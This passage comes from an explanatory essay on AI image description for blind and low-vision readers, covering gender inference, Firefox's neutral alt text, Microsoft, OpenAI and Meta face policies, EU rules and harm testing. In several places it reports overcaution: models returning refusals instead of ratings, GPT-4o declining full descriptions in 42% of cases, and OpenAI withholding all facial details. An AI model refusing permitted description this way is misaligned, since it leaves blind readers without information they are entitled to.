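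The figure of 53% is not an estimate of how many words in ordinary alt text suggest gender, because the people who supplied the 50 attributes were looking for signs of gender. In that set, attributes with high ratings for women tended to have low ratings for men (a correlation of −0.61). In the set from novels, the two ratings tended to rise together (0.27), which suggests that many of those attributes were simply common. The set from novels also left out clothes, which Bennett and colleagues' participants suggested describing. On the other hand, some of the remaining 47% may suggest gender too weakly for 16 ratings to reveal it.

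Wan and colleagues also asked about what people would say, which is not quite the same as what a reader would conclude. If people comment on women's smiles more than men's, "a wide smile" could score higher for women even if a reader would not infer from it that the person was a woman. Participants rated each attribute without the rest of a description. They were recruited from the general public, so we can't tell from the study whether people blind from birth have the same associations.

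Even with these reservations, the results make it hard to argue that appearance language keeps gender out of a description. They weaken the argument from autonomy less, because it depends on readers being able to infer something from "short grey hair and gold earrings", not on those words being neutral. If the words had no associations, they would not help a blind reader learn how other people see Fernandes.

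The study does change the estimate of who bears the risk. The threshold rule gave appearance language a harm score of 2 whatever the person's gender. But if a description leads most readers to guess "woman", it does more harm to someone who isn't one. Suppose the harm is still 2 for a woman but 6 for anyone else, which is less than the 10 for a false statement because the reader is only guessing. If *p* is the chance that the person is a woman, the expected harm is 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 − 4*p*. That is lower than the expected harm of saying "woman" (10 − 9*p*) when *p* is below 0.8, and lower than that of saying nothing (6*p*) when *p* is above 0.6. Appearance language is therefore the best choice only when *p* is between 0.6 and 0.8, rather than between 0.33 and 0.89 as before.

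The new numbers are also invented, and they assume that a reader who hears only "person" makes no guess about gender. If she assumes that the speaker is a man, that word also harms women and non-binary people, and the range widens again. Neither wording works well for Fernandes. The ratings suggest that few physical details would lead a reader to think of a non-binary person, so she would probably learn that someone is non-binary only from that person's own statement.

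A developer could use the study to examine a system's vocabulary. Wan and colleagues trained a model to predict the human ratings, and its predictions for attributes outside the training data had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. Dropping every word with a high score would be a mistake, since descriptions would then leave out details such as earrings for readers who can't see them. It would be better to look for loaded synonyms, for instance if a system called women's hands "delicate" and men's "slim". Such choices seem to depend partly on who writes the description. When Wan and colleagues applied their model to 100 older works of fiction, male authors described male characters in slightly less feminine terms than female authors did (4.06 against 4.22).

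General-purpose language models are less dependable for judging their own wording. Wan and colleagues put the same question to 16 of them. Ratings from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, matched the human averages most closely, with a correlation of 0.67. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B matched least closely, with a correlation of 0.17. The models' ratings clustered in the middle of the scale, so they tended to understate strong associations. Some models also returned refusals instead of ratings, mostly when the question was about a non-binary person.

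### What models write when nobody specifies the wording

Wan and colleagues cite Marin-Llobet and colleagues as evidence that recent models increasingly describe people without inferring their identity, but the evidence is narrower than that. Marin-Llobet and colleagues generated pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, usually 60 per occupation, and had a person discard any that showed gender. They gave the remaining pictures to four downloadable vision-language models. When prompted to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost always used gender-neutral words. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes assigned a gender, and called 80% of the delivery drivers male.

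The person's gender could not be seen in these pictures. Marin-Llobet and colleagues report that the models state gender accurately when it is clearly visible. The study therefore doesn't show that a model would write "person" for someone who looks like a woman, and Fernandes could not rely on a model to do so.

The models also dropped the neutral wording when Marin-Llobet and colleagues told them to guess "male" or "female" in one word. All four chose "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of hairdressers in the United States are women. The models usually chose "male" for florists and babysitters too, and makeup artists were the only group that every model mostly labeled "female". Real photographs of construction workers and nurses gave similar results.

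Marin-Llobet and colleagues meant this prompt to probe the models, not to imitate normal use, but it resembles a question a blind reader might well ask. A service could give her a careful first description and then, when she asked whether the hairdresser was a man or a woman, guess confidently from very little evidence. The four models are small, and the large commercial models behind popular description apps may handle the question better. A developer can check this by testing follow-up questions as well as first descriptions.

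The models also responded to clothing. In one model, changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the strength of the female association in its internal representation, and a pink hat roughly halved the male association for construction workers. These cues, which would also sway many people, therefore affect the model before it writes any text.

### Firefox leaves gender out

Mozilla chose neutral wording for a tool in its Firefox browser whose only purpose is accessibility. Since 2024, Firefox has been able to draft alt text when someone adds an image to a PDF. A small model on the user's computer writes the draft, so the image never leaves the machine.

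Mozilla first trained the model on human-written captions for two public collections of photographs. Mozilla's *Help us improve our alt text generation model* explains that annotators nearly always described a person on a skateboard as a man, and that a model trained on such captions could misgender people. *Building the Model Behind PDF.js Alt Text* (2025), by the engineer who built the model, adds that some captions were fatphobic. Mozilla therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the captions. According to the same engineer's *All I Want for Christmas is a Better Alt Text* (2025), the share of captions in one collection that mentioned gender fell from 67% to 0%, and the share that mentioned race or ethnicity fell from 27% to 1%. Mentions of age fell only from 19% to 17%, largely because age is often relevant, such as when the picture shows a child.

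These figures describe the training captions, not the finished model's output, though a model trained on no gendered captions will probably write few. The engineer wanted to remove demographic details only where the picture did not require them. But if almost no mention of gender survived among 31,014 captions, the rewriting must have removed some that mattered. He also measured how close the new captions were in meaning to the old ones. The average score was 0.899, just under the 0.90 he takes to mean the core meaning has survived. An average can't show whether a missing word was essential to a particular picture.

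There is a good case for Mozilla's choice, even though it goes against Katzman and colleagues' example of a developer who builds for blind people and decides that erasure is the worse error. According to Mozilla's *Add alt text to images in your PDFs using Firefox*, the model's text is a first draft for the person who adds the image, who may know exactly who is in it. That person can change "a person" to "my grandmother" before any blind reader hears it. If they don't edit the draft, the reader first hears a notice that the description is automatic. The person adding the image can easily add a missing tag but might overlook a wrong one when in a hurry.

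The defence depends on having an author to review the draft. In *Experimenting with local alt text generation in Firefox Nightly* (2024), Mozilla said it ultimately wanted to offer the feature to screen reader users as they browse the web, where nobody would check the text first. It had apparently not done so by September 2026, when its *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* still listed the feature as part of the PDF viewer. If Mozilla does extend it, readers will lose more when gender is left out, and the company should reconsider that choice.

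Neutral wording is not the main reason these descriptions tell readers so little. Mozilla published a comparison using a photograph of an office birthday party. Its own model wrote "A person is standing in front of a cake with candles." GPT-4o, asked for one sentence, mentioned a group of people celebrating in an office and "a smiling woman in the background". Mozilla's version leaves out the party as well as the woman's gender.

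### Using people's own words

Fernandes is the best source for how to describe Fernandes. Under the University of Colorado Boulder's guide, writers who know who is in a picture should use the language that those people use for themselves. Hanley and colleagues consider an automatic version, in which a platform identifies the person and adds details that the person has shared elsewhere. This is similar to the use of profile pronouns suggested by participants in Bennett and colleagues' study. It remains unclear whether the added details would be relevant, since a biography written for poetry readers may not suit a report on a council meeting. It is also unclear whether people would consent, since they may not want strangers to hear what they have told friends.

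The system can use a person's name or their own description only if it knows who they are. Face recognition can identify them, but Hanley and colleagues warn that people who must choose between having a machine guess their gender and letting it recognise their face may want neither. Blind users might also feel that they were pushing their friends into that choice. Often the software doesn't need to recognise anyone. The newspaper's reporter was at the meeting and knows who spoke, so the newspaper can put the name in the alt text, along with a description that Fernandes has approved.

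A description may need to include a person's appearance as well as their name. The name means little to a reader who has never heard of the person, and even a close friend may like to know that the person's hair colour has changed. Cooper Hewitt's sample text for a portrait of Michelle Obama includes both her name and her skin tone.

### Leaving the details until the reader asks

Cooper Hewitt writes a short and a long description for the same picture. The screen reader reads out the short one by default, and the visitor can choose to hear the long one. For the council meeting, the short version could be "Lata Fernandes speaking at a council meeting about step-free access, in a wheelchair", and the long one could include the hair and earrings. People then hear those details only if they choose to, so Fernandes's looks don't distract from a story about a railway station.

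This arrangement works only if the reader can tell that there is more to hear. If the short version is just "a person speaking at a lectern", nothing in it would prompt the reader to ask about a wheelchair. The short version should therefore include relevant details, even sensitive ones.

A system that waits for a reader to ask about gender still has to choose how to answer. If the newspaper had not supplied a name and a reader asked whether the speaker was a man or a woman, the system could guess, refuse to answer or describe the speaker's appearance. A guess would misgender Fernandes, and a refusal would leave the reader with less information than any sighted reader has. A description could say that the picture doesn't show the speaker's gender, then mention the short grey hair and the gold earrings. The reader might still conclude that the speaker is a woman, as most sighted strangers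 do, but she would know that the conclusion was her own.

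## Serving both uses from one model

On 21 June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering new customers some features of its Face service, which other companies build into their own software. These features estimated people's gender, age and emotion, and reported smiles, hair, facial hair and makeup. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. But Microsoft kept the same capabilities for "a set of controlled accessibility scenarios", and said it would go on using them in Seeing AI, its app for blind and low-vision people. Microsoft's policy for the technology therefore depended on its use, much as Katzman and colleagues suggest.

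### What Microsoft's reasons support

Microsoft doubted that the technology could read emotions. Researchers don't agree on what an emotion is, and the link between facial expressions and feelings varies across regions, groups of people and situations. The company also feared that customers would use guesses about sensitive attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Fortune noted at the time that companies had used such technology to monitor job applicants during interviews.

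The fear of misuse is the only reason for withdrawing emotion recognition that supports an exception for accessibility. A job applicant may be rejected because software labels them nervous, while a blind person who hears that her friend looks happy is unlikely to use that against the friend. But if faces don't reliably show what people feel, emotion labels are unreliable in both settings, and a blind user is less able than an interviewer to notice a wrong one. Microsoft could have withdrawn emotion labels everywhere and still let Seeing AI report smiles, which are visible.

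In the withdrawal, Microsoft also did not distinguish identity language from appearance language. It listed hair, facial hair and makeup as "identity attributes" along with gender, although most of Bennett and colleagues' participants wanted this kind of visible detail in place of a gender. A company could use beards and makeup to sort customers by gender, so there is some reason to restrict these attributes too. But losing them would have harmed a description app more than losing the word "woman".

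Seeing AI has offered estimates of age, gender and emotion, and can name people whose faces the user has saved. It is unclear how many of these estimates the 2026 version still offers. The exception was also narrower than "accessibility" suggests, because Microsoft's only example was its own app. A small company building a competing app for blind users had no promise of the same access. The Emotional AI Lab, a research group, noted in its *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* that Microsoft had spoken of ending "open-ended API access", which stops short of giving up the capability.

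### What happens with a single policy

A developer who applies one policy to every product will usually end up with the policy that suits the largest use. In the earlier examples, the harm from a wrong "woman" tag was 10 in both uses. The harm from a missing tag was 1 in a search index and 6 for a screen reader, and the harm from a true tag was 2 in a search index and 1 for a screen reader. If 90% of a service's pictures go to search indexes and 10% to screen readers, the average harm is 1.5 for a missing tag and 1.9 for a true one, so the developer should remove the tag for everybody, however accurate the system is.

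The tag is worth showing only when screen readers account for more than a sixth of the pictures. Even when they account for half, the threshold is 0.83, compared with 0.67 for a service that only blind people use. Blind and low-vision people are a small minority on almost any general service, so a developer who bases a single policy on average harm will tend to ignore what they lose. Separate policies avoid this if the developer can keep the uses apart.

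| Control | Who decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | The developer, by approving customers or keeping a feature for its own apps | An approved customer finds another use for the feature, or another service supplies the same information |
| Request setting | The customer, each time its software sends a picture | The customer never changes the default |
| Separate instructions | The company that builds the product, in text that the model receives before the user's question | The model doesn't follow them, or a user's question draws it away from them |
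| Output filter | Whoever runs the software between the model and the reader | It removes words the reader needs and misses words that hint at the same thing |

The newspaper with the photograph of Lata Fernandes could use one vision-language model for both its picture archive and its alt text. It might instruct the model to list only places, objects and events for the archive, but to give visible details and the reporter-supplied name in the alt text. These instructions don't change what the model can infer, so "woman" can still appear in the index if the archive's instructions fail.

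Microsoft also restricted access to face recognition, which matches a face to a known person. Since June 2022, new customers have had to apply and describe their intended use, and existing customers without approval lost access a year later. Fortune cites Uber, which used the technology to check that drivers matched their accounts. Applications help Microsoft refuse obviously harmful projects, but they only describe what customers plan to do, so Microsoft would need another way to find out if those plans changed.

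### A setting for gender in Azure's captions

Microsoft still offers gendered descriptions through Azure's image captioning service, which writes a sentence about a picture. According to Microsoft's *Image captions (version 4.0)*, the captions contain "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" by default, and customers can change a setting to get "person" instead. Retkowsky (2023), in *Image Analysis with Azure Computer Vision 4.0 Captioning and Dense Captioning*, describes the setting as a way to choose whether to allow "probabilistic gender inference" in alt text and Seeing AI.

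This leaves the decision to the customer, who knows more than Microsoft about who will read the caption. However, customers who don't think about the setting get the default. A company that captions millions of pictures for a search index without looking at the setting will store gender words in bulk, and the earlier figures give the weakest case for including them in that use. With a neutral default, the developer of a description app would have to turn gender words on, but that developer has more reason to read the documentation.

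The captions also weaken the restriction on the Face service. Azure can describe up to ten regions of a picture as well as the whole, and it gives the position of each region. A customer who lost Face's gender estimates in 2023 could therefore use these captions to get "a man" or "a woman" for some of the people in a photograph. The captions would be less systematic than Face, since they may not mention everyone, but a developer who restricts an inference in one service needs to check whether another still provides it.

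The neutral setting doesn't always work. In *Bug for gender neutral caption*, a user called mm reported getting "a person with her eyes closed", which still reveals to the listener which gender the system predicted. The fault suggests that the service writes a gendered sentence and then replaces the nouns. If so, the setting is an output filter that misses pronouns.

Microsoft's *Overview* of alt text generation warns that captions occasionally call a man "woman" or an adult woman "girl", and recommends the newer service partly because it has the gender-neutral setting. For the older service, it suggests accepting captions with a confidence of at least 0.4. This threshold is a poor way to control gender errors because each caption gets only one score. In Microsoft's example from the newer service, "a man pointing at a screen" scores 0.49. A customer can't tell whether the uncertainty is about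 the man, the pointing or the screen, and can only keep or discard the whole caption.

### OpenAI's model in Be My Eyes' app

Microsoft controls both Seeing AI and much of the technology behind it, whereas Be My Eyes built Be My AI on a model supplied by OpenAI. Early testers of Be My AI could ask about people's faces. In July 2023, The New York Times reported that Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, no longer could. The app now told him that faces had been obscured for privacy reasons. Mosen was disappointed and thought he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

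Obscuring a face before the model receives the picture is a stronger control than any in the table, because no instruction from Be My Eyes or question from the user can then recover the person's expression or beard. But it also removes details that any passer-by could see, along with those that would identify someone.

OpenAI explained its position in the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, a safety report published that September, citing privacy, privacy laws and the risk of bias. But it also reported that testers wanted to know about their own faces and the faces of people they met and people in social media posts. It said it was working on a way to describe faces without naming anyone. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person.

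Describing people without identifying them is practical because a model can do it in every product without knowing whether the person asking is blind. It gives readers like Mosen much of what they asked for, but it leaves out names, which are often what readers most want to know about friends.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 focus more on what customers do. They forbid face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and classifying people by personal traits or biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. They also forbid inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. None of these rules mentions accessibility. OpenAI presumably aimed the rule on sensitive attributes at profiling, but a cautious developer might read it as a reason to stop an app from saying that someone in a photograph looks Asian.

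When two companies share control, a user may not know which one to complain to. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study, the participant who found that Be My AI had left out "inappropriate" parts of an image could not tell from the answer whether OpenAI's training, Be My Eyes' instructions or a filter was responsible. An app could partly solve this by telling users when it has withheld something and which company's rule applies.

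### Face recognition at Meta

Facebook's alt text could once name a user's friends who had allowed face recognition. In November 2021, Facebook's parent company, Meta, shut down the face recognition system, citing "growing societal concerns". It deleted more than a billion faceprints, the strings of numbers that represent people's faces, according to Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses*. Next Reality's *Meta Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* reports that a judge had approved a $650 million settlement that February in a case about Facebook's use of face recognition to tag photographs in Illinois.

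Meta said that the alt text had been identifying people in about 4% of photographs. After the change, the alt text could still include the number of people in a photograph but not their names. Meta could in theory have kept face recognition for alt text alone, but it would have had to store faceprints of everyone a blind user might come across, including many people with no blind friends. A gender tag doesn't require stored faceprints, so it is easier than a name to offer to just one group of users.

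Meta has since built a new system, Name Tag, for its smart glasses. Pixel Envy's *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses* quotes *The New York Times*'s description of an internal document from May 2025. The document set out a plan to release Name Tag to people attending a conference for the blind, and then to the general public. Meta did not release it to the conference attendees that year.

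In June 2026, WIRED found inactive code for the feature in the glasses' companion app, which was on more than 50 million phones. The software would turn each face the glasses captured into a faceprint and compare it with others stored on the phone. It would also crop and store the faces it didn't recognise. Meta's spokesperson said the feature did not exist, but an outside researcher made the code recognise a photograph of the philosopher Michel Foucault. Meta removed nearly all of the code the next day, as *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) also reported.

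Meta would not tell WIRED that June whether it had built the tool for blind users. In July its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a version that would name only people the wearer had already met, and a company spokesperson said it would answer requests from blind and low-vision people. Meta said it was exploring the idea and was not building a link to a central database of faces. Next Reality later found no launch date and no feature on sale.

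Keeping the faceprints on the wearer's phone may help Meta comply with state privacy laws, but the courts have not settled the matter. WIRED reports that one judge let a case against Apple's photo app proceed in 2021, while other courts sided with Apple over Face ID and with Samsung over its photo app. The results depended less on where the data was stored than on who controlled it. Who supplies the database also matters to the people whose faces the glasses scan, because a list the wearer builds from introductions can identify far fewer strangers than one Meta fills from public profiles.

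### The European rules on race and emotion

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain inferences from faces since February 2025. Its ban on inferring emotion depends on the use, while its ban on inferring race depends on what the system infers. The first covers workplaces and education, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. Under the second, nobody may sell or use a system that sorts individuals by their biometric data, such as measurements of the face, to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The second ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, and its list does not include gender, age or disability.

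Neither ban has an exception for accessibility as such. This could matter for blind users of a bracelet from the startup HapWare, which works with smart glasses. According to *Space Daily*, its software interprets the mood of the person the wearer is talking to and presses a matching pattern on the wearer's arm. The ban on emotion inference would not apply if a blind person used the bracelet at a family dinner in Europe. If she wore it to a meeting with colleagues, it would have to qualify under the medical or safety exception, which the European Commission interpreted narrowly in its February 2025 guidelines.

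The law somewhat favours describing appearance. The Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, exclude obvious expressions such as a smile from emotion recognition unless the system uses them to infer a feeling, so "smiling" is safer than "happy". Describing brown skin is likewise safer than calling someone Asian. It is less certain whether a sentence written by a vision-language model counts as sorting people by biometric data. The Act exempts a minor feature of another service only if the feature is strictly necessary for technical reasons, but alt text can work without naming anyone's race.

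### Accessibility as an excuse

Ariana Aboulafia leads work on disability and technology at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. In *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, Aboulafia (2026) accuses Meta of using accessibility as a "Trojan horse" for face recognition. Her best evidence is the planned launch, which would have introduced the feature to the people with the strongest claim to it and then sold it to everyone else. She also quotes the American Foundation for the Blind, which describes the glasses as "an accessibility tool only by coincidence".

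The benefits that Meta advertises for its glasses don't depend on recognising anyone. Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026) describes how Donald Overton, an army veteran who lost his sight in Iraq, uses the glasses to find his way through airports and read restaurant menus. His experience is a reason to sell glasses with a camera, but not a reason to add face recognition.

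Still, blind people's demand for face recognition didn't originate with Meta. Aboulafia accepts that some blind people already use it to tell who is there, and neither Mosen's complaint nor Matt King's wish to hear when a picture showed Donald Trump concerned smart glasses. A narrower product is also possible. WIRED reports that the version Bosworth described would name only people the wearer had already met.

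In April 2026, 75 organisations asked Meta to abandon face recognition in its glasses. ACLU of Massachusetts' *Coalition Letter to Meta Regarding FRT Feature* (2026) warns that stalkers, abusive partners and immigration agents could identify people without their knowledge. The signatories hold that no opt-out or design change could make the feature safe. They don't discuss blind users or what those users would lose without it.

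Meta can't rely on the purpose of the glasses to limit their use. Meta and its partner sold about seven million pairs in 2025, presumably mostly to sighted people, and the glasses can't detect whether the wearer is blind. Asking for proof of disability would be intrusive and wouldn't stop a blind person from misusing the feature or lending the glasses to someone else. Limiting whom the system can recognise is more promising because it works regardless of who wears the glasses. However, it would protect strangers on a train much better than it would protect a woman from a former partner, who could add her face to his list and get an alert when she walked past.

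Describing people is much less dangerous than naming them. If an app says that the person across the room has grey hair and gold earrings, a sighted stalker learns nothing he couldn't see, while a blind user learns something she had no other way to find out. A name gives both of them new information. The argument that a ban harms those who need the information most is therefore strong for appearance, and OpenAI's early decision to withhold all facial details seems to have been too broad. For names, the same argument supports a tool that recognizes people from a list the user makes herself, but not one that uses a database of everyone with a public profile. Descriptions in bulk are a separate danger because a company could use them to sort thousands of people, so Microsoft had good reason to treat a general service differently from an app that answers one person at a time.

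The other charge is that companies hold products for disabled people to a lower standard, as some of Bennett and colleagues' participants feared. The clearest example is Microsoft's decision to keep emotion inference for Seeing AI just after publicly questioning its scientific basis. An accessibility exception can justify giving blind people information that a company withholds from employers or advertisers, but the evidence that the information is true should be stronger than for other uses, because a blind reader has fewer ways to catch a mistake.

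The cameras also record blind people. Meta's glasses show a light while filming, and the company says that covering it now disables the camera. Aboulafia points out that a blind passer-by can't see the light.

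## Checking whether the choice worked

After a platform removes the tag "woman", anyone can search for the word to confirm that it is gone, but finding out whether the removal helped takes more work. Pictures of women may now be missing from searches for "protest", and the system may still apply tags such as "hairstyle" to women but not to men. A developer who keeps "woman" for blind and low-vision readers has to find out how often the tag is wrong, and for whom.

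### Five ways to measure a harm

Katzman and colleagues sorted the tests researchers had proposed for image tagging into five approaches. Examples from their paper show that any of the five can reveal erasure.

| Approach | What the tester does | A possible sign of erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Looks for tags, pictures or combinations of the two that she has already judged to be a problem | The list of tags has "Bible" but not "Quran" or "Torah" |
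| Distribution | Compares how often the system applies each tag to different groups | Dishes from the Global North get their own names, while dishes from the Global South get "food" |
| Performance | Compares the system's accuracy for different groups | The system recognises objects more accurately in pictures from the Global North |
| Perturbation | Changes one thing in a picture and sees whether the tags change | The system fails to apply "person" after the tester adds an assistive device |
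| Internals | Examines how the model arrived at a tag, for instance by mapping the parts of the picture that influenced it most | The model ignores wheelchair users when it applies "people" to a group |

Each approach can also reveal the other three harms, so the choice of test doesn't settle which harm is present. Measuring accuracy, for example, reveals stereotyping if a system applies "doctor" more accurately to men than to women, and demeaning if it applies "human" more accurately to white people than to others. A high accuracy score can also be a warning of reification, because a system can seem to apply gender tags perfectly only if the tester has accepted that gender is visible in a picture.

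A single result can also fit more than one harm. In another of Katzman and colleagues' examples, a tester adds a cheongsam, a Chinese dress, to a picture and the system tags it "costume". They class this as demeaning. But if the system has no tag for a cheongsam, the result is also a case of erasure, which needs a different fix. Blocking "costume" would remove the demeaning tag, but the system still couldn't identify the dress. Katzman and colleagues therefore advise testers to use several approaches and to state which harm they are looking for.

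Corvi and colleagues apply their definitions to one output at a time and leave comparisons between groups to later work. A tester who also judged outputs one at a time could approve every tag on a congresswoman's portrait because each was true, and never notice that portraits of her male colleagues had received different tags. Corvi and colleagues also point out that some effects don't appear in outputs. To learn whether a system discourages people from taking part in public debate, for example, researchers would have to study people's behaviour over time.

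### An early attempt with captions

In 2022, *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* applied several of these approaches to whole sentences. All four of its authors had worked with Katzman. They used VinVL, a leading captioning system at the time but now long out of date, to caption 17,360 photographs from COCO, which were taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and 14,560 pictures from Conceptual Captions, which were gathered from the web with their alt text. The researchers intended to develop measures, not to evaluate VinVL.

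For COCO, they compared VinVL's captions with human-written captions, human labels for the objects in each picture, and the labels from VinVL's vision model. This helped them trace errors. If a caption had a fault that wasn't in the vision model's labels, the fault came from the language model or from the human captions it had learned from.

They first looked for stereotypes among words that the picture did not seem to support, such as a word for someone's mood or for an object that wasn't there. At least one such word appeared in 65% of the COCO captions and 79% of the others. These figures are very loose upper limits on stereotyping. For example, the software could count "street" as an error where people had labelled a "road", because its dictionary lists a street as a kind of road.

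The researchers also examined objects that the captions mentioned correctly, allowing for the size and position of everything in the picture. VinVL was less likely to mention a tie when the main person looked like a woman, and less likely to mention a dress when the person looked like a man. It showed such differences for 23 types of object by gender and 20 by skin tone. But the researchers started with 500 types, and 500 tests at the 95% level would produce about 25 differences by chance. The results for ties and dresses are plausible because they fit a familiar pattern. The others would need a second test on new pictures.

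Demeaning words were hard to count because many words have both harmless and insulting senses. When the researchers considered only each word's most common sense, they found no insulting words in VinVL's COCO captions and 28 captions with insulting words in the other set. When they counted a word if any of its senses was insulting, the totals rose to 977 and 613. They also searched for four specific insults, including calling a woman a "girl" and calling a Black person an animal, and found 27 cases in VinVL's COCO captions and 178 in people's. People had more chances to offend because each COCO picture has five human captions. VinVL's wording was also less varied, which the researchers think helped its scores on insulting words. A system that writes "a person playing tennis" under every picture of a tennis court would score well for avoiding insults even if readers disliked its captions.

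One comparison tested whether captions left out people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin. VinVL's captions did, by 1.1 percentage points, but the margin of error was 1.6 points, so there may be no difference. The researchers warn developers against tailoring a fix to one measure unless they also check it against other measures. For instance, filtering out words that are insulting only in some contexts can erase the people who use those words for themselves.

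### Which errors people mind

A tester who counts stereotypes has to know which associations are stereotypes and whether they hurt anyone. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, put these questions to the public. They first asked 80 people in the United States which of 80 objects were stereotypically associated with men or women. More than half the participants chose 13 objects, including handbags and trucks. Nobody chose 18 others, among them the keyboard, which earlier researchers had used as an example of a male stereotype. A tester who treats every difference between men and women as a stereotype will therefore count some that the public doesn't recognise.

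In the next experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether stereotypical errors in image search affect what people believe and do. They asked 600 participants to imagine searching their phone for a photograph of someone with a particular object, such as an oven. Some saw results that wrongly included pictures of women, and others saw results that wrongly included men. A third group saw women among the results for a neutral object such as a bowl. Participants then answered questions about men and women, and tagged and captioned some pictures. The researchers expected the stereotypical errors to have an effect, but found no significant one. However, participants saw only one page of results, so the experiment can't rule out an effect from years of such errors.

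The errors did affect how people felt. Women in a group of 100 participants rated errors that reinforced a stereotype 1.06 points more personally harmful than neutral errors, on a scale from 0 to 9. The difference for men was 0.18 points, too small to be reliable. In a larger study with 300 people and 60 objects, the differences were 0.67 points for women and 0.33 points for men.

In that larger study, men found errors that went against a stereotype more upsetting than errors that reinforced one, by 0.34 points. The reaction was strongest for errors involving things people wear, such as a false "lipstick" tag on a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that some men see such errors as a threat to their masculinity, or that the ratings reflect transphobia. If so, they argue, developers should give these reactions less weight. Developers can't base decisions directly on the ratings. If they simply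 averaged them, they might put more effort into preventing false "lipstick" tags on men than false "oven" tags on women.

The threshold rule assigned each tag a single figure for the harm of using it wrongly. These results suggest that the harm also depends on who is pictured, since a false "oven" upsets women more on a picture of a woman than on a picture of a man. Wang and colleagues conclude that a higher threshold for sensitive tags is not enough. But separate thresholds for men and women would again require the system to infer gender. The study is less informative about image description for blind readers, because it covered only wrong tags in photo search and compared only men and women.

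### How models react to a named disability

*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) kept each picture the same and changed the prompt. The study gave 15 models 200 computer-generated pictures of people at work and in everyday life. Each model first described the person in each picture, then did so nine more times with prompts suggesting that the person might have a certain kind of disability, such as a hearing or mobility disability. This produced 1,800 pairs of answers for each model.

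In one example, a person was first described as working at a computer in a calm, professional office. When the prompt mentioned mental health disorders, the same person was described as "withdrawn and tense", and the lighting as a possible sign of emotional strain.

Another language model compared the two answers in each pair, and Panda and colleagues report that its judgments largely matched those of human judges with experience of disability. Unsupported claims of this kind appeared in 94% of the second answers from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, in 39% from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 37% from xAI's Grok 4. Outright stereotypes were much rarer, at about 10% for the worst model. Speculation was most common for white men and least common for Black women.

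OpenAI's GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unsupported claims, at just under 3%, but it also declined to give a full description in 42% of cases. A test that counted only false or speculative statements would rank it first, even though a blind reader might not. Tests of description tools therefore need to count refusals as missing information.

Panda and colleagues then tried a prompt designed to prevent speculation. Gemma's rate fell from 94% to 32% and Grok's from 37% to 1%, and stereotypes almost vanished. GPT-4o's refusals barely changed.

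An important weakness of the audit is that it put the disability in the prompt rather than in the picture, and a request to describe someone "considering they may have" a disorder practically invites speculation. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a model speculates when a picture shows a wheelchair. They are more relevant to a service that gives the model text along with the picture. The headline about step-free access, for example, might prompt a model to call Lata Fernandes "determined". The newspaper should test its descriptions with and without the headline. The audit's rates are a reason to run this test, but they don't predict its results because all these models have newer successors.

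### A test plan for a social media platform

A platform that has blocked "gorilla" and removed "woman" from its tags should first check for the banned words everywhere the tags go, including the search index and ad-placement software. This check, which can be mostly automated, should cover every language the platform supports and closely related words such as "ape" and "waitress".

To find groups whose pictures no longer appear in search results, the platform needs pictures whose contents it already knows. It could ask volunteers from many groups for photographs of weddings, work, worship and protests, along with the words they would use to search for them. It would then run those searches and count how many of each group's pictures came back.

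Suppose a search for "wedding" finds 180 of 200 church weddings and 120 of 200 Hindu weddings. It finds 75% of the pictures overall, but misses 10% of the church weddings and 40% of the Hindu ones. The platform should also check the first page of results separately. Wang and colleagues note that enough wrong pictures can crowd out the right ones, so a correctly tagged wedding may still be too far down for anyone to find.

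The platform removed the tag "woman" on purpose, so an empty search for that word is not a failure. The platform can instead check whether searches for "scientist" or "protest" still find women as reliably as men. Running the same searches before and after the removal would show whether it caused any gap.

Volunteers can also say how they identify. The researchers who tested VinVL had to rely on other people's guesses about gender and skin tone, and acknowledged that this may have mislabelled some people in the pictures. For this purpose, accurate information about a few thousand pictures is more useful than guesses about a million, even though volunteers are not typical users.

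### What a clean sample can hide

If the platform also checks 3,000 randomly chosen pictures and finds no demeaning tags, it can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate of such tags is below about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.001. At the 350 million daily uploads that Hanley and colleagues reported for Facebook, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 350,000 demeaning tags a day. Reese (2024), in *Online Images Speak Louder Than Words When It Comes to Gender Stereotypes*, puts the number of images posted across the internet in 2023 at more than 3.2 billion a day. At that volume, the same rate would mean more than 3.2 million demeaning tags a day.

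The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the sample is too small to tell. When a sample has no errors, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of pictures. This applies to each group separately, so if only 300 of the 3,000 pictures show Black people, the error rate for them could be as high as 1 in 100.

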